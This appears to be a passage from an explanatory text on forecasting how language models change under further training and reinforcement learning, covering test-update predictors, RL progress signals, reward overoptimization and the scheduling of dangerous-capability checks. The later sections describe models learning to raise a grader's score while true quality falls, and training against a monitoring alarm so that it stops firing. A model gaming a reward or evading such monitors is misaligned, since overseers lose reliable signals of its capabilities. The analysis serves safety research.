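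Liu, Zhou and Wang made four copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy for eight updates on 32 examples of one of four artificial tasks (converting between data formats, chaining two rules, rewriting symbols, or aggregating the entries of a table). Before and after this training, they measured five abilities (mathematics, code, science, reading and general text), each as the negative of the average loss on 32 held-out examples. The five starting values and the four sets of five changes are the 25 numbers.

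Two predictors estimate how much the same five abilities change after eight updates on real mathematics, code, science or reading questions. One is a regression that learns from other model families how the 20 changes relate to these five. The other is a weighted sum that treats mathematics training, for example, as a mixture of the four test episodes. It estimates the proportions from other families and applies them to the new model's own responses to the episodes.

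### Which responses the tests determine

The weighted sum can work only if the later training pushes the model in a direction that the test episodes cover. Suppose there are two directions, and a pair of numbers *a* describes how strongly an episode pushes the model in each. For small pushes, the response is approximately *Ba*, where *B* is an unknown matrix specific to the checkpoint.

The first test, (1, 0), raises mathematics by 6 points and code by 1. The second, (1, 1), raises both by 4. Later training uses *a* = (1, 2), which is twice the second test minus the first, so its response must be 2 × (4, 4) − (6, 1) = (2, 7). The engineer gets this answer without working out *B*.

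If the second test had been (2, 0), the response would have been (12, 2), which the first test already implies. The model's reaction to the second direction would remain unknown. The later training might produce (2, 7) or (16, −5), and both would fit the measurements. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that, in general, the tests determine the response to a later episode, whatever *B* is, if and only if that episode is a linear combination of the tests.

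Tests that barely differ satisfy the rule but magnify errors. With tests (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), you find the response to the second direction by subtracting the first test's response from the second's and multiplying by 10, so an error of 0.2 points in one response becomes an error of 2 points. For a fixed total strength, the worst-case error is smallest when the tests are perpendicular, equally strong and cover every direction.

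Nobody knows how many directions matter in a real model. Liu, Zhou and Wang define their four test episodes as the four axes, so the tests span the space by construction. Whether mathematics training lies in that space has to be tested by experiment. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) chooses its directions deliberately, training copies of a network for 100 updates on tasks that are similar to the earlier training, opposed to it, or unrelated to it.

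### Results on unseen model families

In the first experiment, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo each served in turn as the unseen family. Liu, Zhou and Wang then stored predictions for two more families, GLM and Granite, before training those models on any target task. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the responses in the families used for fitting. The matched average is the mean response of the first three families at the same point in their runs, and it doesn't use the new model's test responses. In the first column, it also excludes the family being tested.

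| Predictor | Qwen, Mistral and OLMo in turn | GLM | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores only | 9.99 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Matched average | 7.91 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Regression on test responses | 7.77 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum of test responses | 7.78 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

In the first experiment, both methods that use the test responses cut the squared error by 39.4% compared with current scores alone, which is a weak baseline. Always predicting the plain average response of the other families gives an error of 7.90, and the regression's squared error is only about 3% lower. The pooled figure is also poor evidence about Qwen and OLMo, because Mistral contributed 93% of the squared error of a predictor that used all 25 numbers.

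Liu, Zhou and Wang also shuffled the test responses among the checkpoints of each fitting family and refitted that predictor. On OLMo, it did at least as well with the shuffled responses as with the real ones about 60% of the time. On Qwen and Mistral, it did better with the real responses than with 95% of the shuffles, but by small margins. Much of the apparent gain in this experiment therefore did not come from information about individual checkpoints.

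GLM and Granite provide better evidence. On GLM, the squared error was 71.8% lower with the regression and 78.3% lower with the weighted sum than with current scores, and both methods clearly beat the matched average. On Granite, the regression had an error of 0.544, against 1.172 for current scores. It predicted the size of the changes better than current scores did, but their direction worse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on rises and on falls, was 0.54, compared with 0.65 for current scores and 0.5 for guessing.

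An engineer may only want to know which of the four kinds of training would best serve a given goal. On Granite, the predictor with all 25 numbers was right 64% of the time, which was better than using current scores (53%) but no better than using the matched average (65%).

### The reversed sign for science

On GLM, the weighted sum got the direction wrong for every clear change that followed science training, while the regression got them all right. Liu, Zhou and Wang repeated the science training four more times from each of the 27 checkpoints. The direction of the effect on science never changed, so noise in the GLM measurements doesn't explain the weighted sum's errors.

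The proportions probably differ between model families. Suppose science training acts like +0.5 of the table test in one family and −0.4 of it in another. The average is +0.05, and adding a third family to the fit can flip its sign. A later comparison of the proportions fitted separately to all five families found an average cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.70 for mathematics and 0.65 for code, but 0.06 for science and −0.02 for reading. A weighted sum therefore needs proportions that stay the same across families. This is another form of the stability condition for link functions.

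After the GLM result, Liu, Zhou and Wang used the first three families to choose a method for each kind of training. They chose the regression for code and science. On Granite, this combination had an error of 0.554, slightly worse than using the regression for every kind.

### Longer training

Eight updates are a tiny fraction of a real training stage, and the method became less accurate as the training it predicted grew longer. On nine GLM checkpoints, the predictor with all 25 numbers had 45% less error than current scores when predicting four updates ahead, 37% less for eight and 25% less for sixteen, even though the test episodes grew to the same length.

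The effects of a small update also do not scale up reliably. Wang applied the same nanoGPT update at an eighth, a quarter, a half, three quarters and full strength. Some responses grew in proportion to the update's strength, but others levelled off, accelerated, turned back or changed sign.

Researchers can instead measure how a model responds to longer training. *No Second Run* (2026) post-trains base models on increasing amounts of data and finds that most scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of that amount. Suppose model A scores 30% after 1,000 examples and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while model B scores 25% and gains 10. They tie at 10,000 examples and B leads beyond that, so choosing between them requires both the starting score and the slope.

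A finished run can serve as a very long test update. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines how to predict which problems a base model will learn to solve in a new reinforcement learning run. Predictions based on which problems had improved in one earlier run were better than those from a combination of signals available before training, in 8 of 8 new runs on one base model and 9 of 10 on another.

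### TuneAhead and the first 100 steps

A test update can also be the first steps of the training run an engineer is considering. TuneAhead, a method from Luo and colleagues, runs 100 steps and makes its forecast by feeding 24 numbers into a set of decision trees. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size and its share of near-duplicates. Ten come from the 100 steps and include the slope and variance of the loss, the gradient norm, and the cosine between successive gradients. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so the two steps point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and have a cosine of zero.

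Luo and colleagues fitted the trees to past fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 370 other runs, the typical error in the predicted MMLU score was 1.47 points.

| Information used | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Dataset description only | 3.50 |
| Ten measurements from the first 100 steps | 3.38 |
| Slope of the loss over those steps | 3.33 |
| Scores of small proxy models | 2.11 |
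| Dataset description and ten measurements | 1.47 |

The slope of the loss alone did as well as all ten training measurements, so the gain came from combining those measurements with the description of the data. The test was also fairly easy, because many of the 370 runs probably closely resembled runs used for fitting. Luo and colleagues made their datasets by subsampling public collections, adding noise to them and generating similar examples. Predictors fitted to fewer runs of two other models had errors of 3.75 and 5.02 points.

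Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, examine how long such a trial should be. They model the remaining uncertainty after *c* steps as a fixed floor plus *Kc*^−α. If each step costs *q* in the same units, the best length is

$$c^*=\left(\frac{\alpha K}{q}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

With *K* = 100 and *q* = 0.01, the best trial lasts 100 steps if α is 1 and about 290 if α is 0.5. In the paper's experiments, uncertainty fell quickly for the sentiment task SST-2 and slowly for GSM8K. This uncertainty was the spread of outcomes across repeated runs, not a forecaster's error, so the formula is better for identifying which tasks need long trials than for setting the exact number of steps.

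### Cost and the continued need for benchmarks

The responses that Liu, Zhou and Wang measure are changes in test results. They add information about the checkpoint that its current scores lack, but someone still has to write test examples for every ability of interest, and the 25 numbers contain no information about abilities nobody thought to test. Each test starts with a fresh optimizer, so the responses also don't reflect differences in the optimizer's memory.

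TuneAhead also needs benchmark scores to fit its trees. Luo and colleagues use about three GPU-hours per fine-tuning run as an illustrative figure. At that rate, 1,300 runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, or three times that with the three seeds they used for each score. When they launched only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55%, they saved 58% of the computing and kept 94.5% of the successful runs. With that saving, an engineer without past runs to reuse would have to screen more than 2,000 candidates to recover even the 3,900 GPU-hours.

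The loss and gradient norm take almost no compute, but the four test episodes require, in total, 32 updates on 128 examples and 800 evaluations of single examples. If training on an example takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one reading takes nearly 1,200 passes, about seven times the 160 needed for the five current scores. That is practical at every saved checkpoint, but not at every training step.

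Trying the candidates directly is a stronger alternative. Each target episode in the study, like each test, took eight updates on 32 examples, so running all four candidates takes as much compute as the four tests and measures the actual responses instead of predicting them. The tests save compute only if an engineer has more than four candidates, or if the candidates run much longer than the tests.

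## Reinforcement learning and signals used to steer a run

The loss in reinforcement learning can't be compared with the loss in pretraining, or even between two steps of the same run. Engineers therefore have to use other signals to judge progress.

### What the policy-gradient loss measures

The aim is to raise the average reward *J*. If π is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *R* is the answer's reward, the gradient of the average reward is

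$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The baseline *b* is usually the average reward. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. Training software minimizes a loss, so engineers give it a formula with the opposite gradient:

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_i A_i\,\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad A_i=R_i-b$$

The program samples the answers, computes the weights *A*, and treats both as constants when it differentiates. The formula therefore has the right gradient at the current parameters, but its value depends on which answers the model happened to write. After the update, the model writes new answers and the program computes new weights, so the next loss comes from a different formula.

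Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, with a reward of 0. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and the baseline is *p*, the average loss is −*p*(1 − *p*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The third column of the table gives the size of the gradient when the model's only parameter is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The last column gives the chance that eight sampled answers are either all right or all wrong.

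| Success rate | Average loss | Gradient of the success rate | Unanimous groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 90% | −0.20 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | −0.05 | 0.01 | 92% |

As the model improves, the loss rises, falls below zero and rises again. The gradient is as small at a 1% success rate as at 99%, so you can't tell from its norm whether the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

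Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, makes the loss even less informative. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, uses the group's average reward as the baseline, and multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the weights in each group add up to zero, so if all answers count equally, the loss is exactly zero however good the model is. The gradient usually isn't zero, so the model still learns, except from groups whose answers all earn the same reward.

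*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that had zero loss on 70% of its steps in a mathematics run and learned steadily on the rest. The book is one author's account of runs on a small budget. Verma recommends logging the share of unanimous groups to see whether the model has anything to learn from. As the table shows, that share doesn't measure how capable the model is.

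### Training reward and held-out scores

Training tries to raise the average reward, so it can replace the loss as a signal, but only if the reward matches the ability the engineer cares about. In one of Verma's runs, a model learned to answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on a separate test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

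The reward in that run combined the answer's overlap with the correct one with scores for how the model searched, such as whether it used its sources and avoided redundant searches. Suppose a reward is the average of an answer score and a search score, both 0.5. If the answer score falls to 0.4 and the search score rises to 0.6, the reward stays at 0.5. To address this, Verma made credit for good searching depend on a correct answer. If the reward in the example were instead the answer score multiplied by (1 + search score)/2, it would fall from 0.375 to 0.32.

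Even an accurate reward measures the ability only under training conditions. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, updating all its weights, and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it beat its starting version by 16.7 points. But when it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 22.2%, while the starting version scored 45.8%. These two scores are averages of three or four repetitions each, and the intervals around them are far apart.

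A similar model kept its AIME score, at 46.7%, when only a small add-on to its weights was trained. Verma concludes that updating every weight caused the loss, but the add-on model was trained for 100 steps instead of 200, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Verma also argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but does not enable it to solve new ones. After training, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence that the model lost any ability. All ten problems that the starting model failed stayed unsolved, which is better evidence that training added none.

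### Entropy and distance from the starting model

A model's entropy over possible next tokens falls when training makes the model more certain, whether or not it is right. In Verma's attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens, so the low entropy was a sign that the run had failed.

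In another run, with a 30-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, an entropy-based rule stopped training at about step 50, when held-out accuracy was 58.6%. Verma resumed the run, and accuracy reached 65.3% at step 70. Entropy had been falling because the model was becoming more certain of correct answers. This example is uncertain, because a later chapter of the book says the run had usable validation scores only up to step 40. The two runs still illustrate why entropy has no stable link function. An engineer needs the held-out score to know whether falling entropy is good or bad.

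Some theories nevertheless measure ability by certainty. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) study a model that trains on the best of its own answers. For tasks without known answers, they measure uncertainty as the average of −ln π over the answers and treat lower uncertainty as higher ability. They cite earlier work in which uncertainty and ability were strongly correlated.

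Their model has two uncertainties, *U*ₛ for an ordinary answer and *U*ᵥ for the answer the model selects as its best:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k(U_s-U_v)-b$$

Since α is larger than β, *U*ₛ falls faster than *U*ᵥ and the gap shrinks exponentially. Suppose *U*ₛ starts at 1.0 and *U*ᵥ at 0.6, α is twice β, and *b* is zero. Then *U*ₛ falls by 0.8 and *U*ᵥ by 0.4, so both end at 0.2. If *U*ᵥ had started at 0.5, both would have ended at zero. The equations can describe how a model becomes certain, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt with complete confidence also has an uncertainty of zero. Each kind of run therefore needs a separate check that low uncertainty reflects high ability.

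The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model measures how much training has changed the model's predictions, but not whether it has improved them. For example, if the starting model gives a right and a wrong answer 50% probability each, a trained model that gives the right answer 90% has a divergence of 0.51, and so does one that gives the wrong answer 90%. Verma computed the divergence on a fixed set of neutral texts and calls it "not an absolute capability proxy". He uses it only to compare runs at the same step, alongside their validation scores.

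An average over all tokens also hides where the change occurred. Verma compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 2,048 tokens of mathematics. Half of the total change in log-probability came from the 5% of tokens where the starting model was least certain. The average divergence can therefore be small even when the model changes a lot at the few points where it chooses between ways of solving a problem.

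### Signals inside the network

Verma also looked for signals in the activations passed between layers, measuring on a fixed batch of text whether they had moved outward from the starting model's activations or inward, towards a smaller version of them. Two runs of the 30-billion-parameter model used different methods to keep training stable. The activations moved outward in the run that reached 65.0% on validation and inward in the run that reached 55.5%. Verma concludes that the direction of movement matters more for capability than its size.

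Two runs are too few to establish a link between the sign of the drift and how well a run does. Verma presents the link as a correlation and did not run an experiment that changed the direction alone. The sign also changed within the better run, from +0.026 at step 50 and +0.059 at step 100 to −0.086 at step 125, while validation accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better solution, but an engineer going by the sign at step 125 would have grouped this run with the weaker one. Elsewhere in the book, Verma describes the movement in the opposite order, inward first and then outward.

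A simpler warning sign was the search agent's number of search steps per question, which jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell in runs that later collapsed. Verma suggests an alarm when this number exceeds 1.5 times its usual value. All four variants tested failed, so the results show how early the warning came but can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

### A target score that rose and then collapsed

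The examples so far involve rewards that differ from the goal, but *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a collapse in the target score itself. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models to solve programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the code worked and 0 otherwise. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the data and reward function did not change.

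This run had a single random seed. Lin then trained chains of ten 20-step rounds, each continuing from the previous one. Success typically rose and then fell within a round, dropping about 17 points on average from peak to end. Most of the drop came in a single step, so Lin concludes that the collapse is sudden. Noise exaggerates the single-step share, because Lin divides the largest single drop by the total drop, and the largest of many noisy changes is partly due to chance.

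Penalizing the model's divergence from its starting point did not help. Lin compared three successive rounds of 50 steps with and without the penalty. The success rates at the end of each round were 7%, 10% and 8% with the penalty, and 6%, 75% and 22% without it. The table has no error bars, but its results don't suggest that a small divergence protects an ability.

Lin also describes the training as causing hidden losses in other abilities, but the main results support a weaker conclusion. After five rounds, models from the plain chain scored 41.5% on held-out Python problems and models from a more cautious training procedure scored 26.8%. On C++ problems, they scored 16.0% and 15.2%, so almost none of the Python advantage carried over. All the models scored about zero on prompts in languages other than English. Without the untrained model's scores on the C++ and non-English tests, the comparison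 can't show whether training reduced either ability.

### How selecting on a signal weakens it

Suppose a signal equals true capability plus an independent error, and both capability and error are normally distributed across recipes with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between signal and capability is then 0.71. If an engineer trains 50 recipes and keeps the one with the best signal, its signal will be about 9.5 points above average, but its capability only about 4.8 points above average. The rest of the apparent gain is favourable error.

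The correlation also falls to 0.38 among the top tenth of recipes by signal, because their signals are all high and errors account for more of the remaining differences. An engineer who relies on the correlation across all recipes will overestimate how well the signal ranks the top ones.

Training on a signal is a stronger form of selection, because each update adjusts the model's parameters to raise that signal. The signal's errors may no longer be random. If the model can find answers that the grader overrates, training will make them more common.

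The best-known experiment on this dates from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose, peaked and declined. When they optimized by choosing the best of many sampled answers, this second score followed approximately

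$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{divergence from the starting model}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4 and returns to zero at 16. For reinforcement learning, the curve was closer to *d*(α − β ln *d*). Larger imitations gave a higher peak. Penalizing the divergence raised the imitated score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true score.

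Lin's run collapsed even though a program, rather than a learned reward model, checked whether the code worked. A more accurate grader therefore removes one cause of failure but does not make the run stable.

### Reading, stopping and training on a signal

The risk depends on how an engineer uses the signal. Reading it does not change the run, so if the recipe resembles those used for calibration, the relationship between signal and capability should still hold, and the worst result is a mistaken belief about the model.

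Stopping on a signal, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, is riskier because it can discard a good run or favour a checkpoint with a lucky reading. But it only chooses among states that ordinary training produced, so it gives the model no incentive to manipulate the signal. Lin tested such a rule on the 7-billion-parameter model. After each round, the next one started from the checkpoint with the highest success rate and could run for at most three steps more than the previous round took to peak, within limits of 8 and 20 steps. Chains with this rule ended at an average of 22.2% across three seeds, compared with 11.8% across five seeds without it, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The untrained model had scored 25% on Lin's held-out Python problems, so the rule apparently limited the damage without producing a lasting gain.

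Lin also simulated early stopping on recordings of the ordinary chains and got 34.2%. Part of the gap between the simulation and the real runs arises because Lin scored the simulation by the highest reading before the stop. If a model's true success rate stays at 20% and an engineer takes 20 readings with a standard error of 5 points, the highest will average about 29%. The rest of the gap may arise because each real round continued from a checkpoint that the recorded chains never continued from.

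Verma found that the reward trailed other signs of improvement by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten steps of flat reward are a poor reason to stop a run.

Adjusting the learning rate or the size of updates in response to a signal is riskier still, because it takes the run outside the conditions in which the signal was calibrated. A forecaster failed for this reason when an intervention held the weight norm fixed. Controlling a signal can also remove a symptom of failure without producing the ability. After entropy collapsed in Verma's software-repair model, Verma limited updates on the likely, highly rewarded tokens that were driving entropy down, and made further changes in five successive versions. The last version kept its entropy and ran stably to step 146, but it did not fix meaningfully more bugs.

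Training directly on the signal is the least safe use, because the model then learns to raise the signal in any way it can. An engineer who is monitoring a dangerous ability should keep the signal out of the training objective and should not keep changing the recipe to make the alarm stop. Repeated changes like that train against the alarm indirectly, because the engineer is selecting recipes that don't set it off.

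### What triggers a capability check

Developers have mostly scheduled checks during a run by compute and time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of training, and every three months to account for fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the intervals may not describe current practice.

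Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy named the cross-entropy loss on a test set as one way to track it. The loss thus helped determine when to run the tests, and the test results were used to judge whether the model had the ability. The loss can serve this purpose even if it is a poor guide to a particular ability. The tests may then come at an inconvenient time, but the judgment still rests on their results.

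Such intervals are still poorly suited to reinforcement learning. The success rate of Lin's model more than tripled in 50 steps, which added almost nothing to the compute used in pretraining. A developer who tests only after a large increase in compute, or every few months, could miss both the rise and the collapse. A signal measured at every step, such as the reward on a set of relevant tasks, could prompt an earlier test. A false alarm would waste only the time the test takes.
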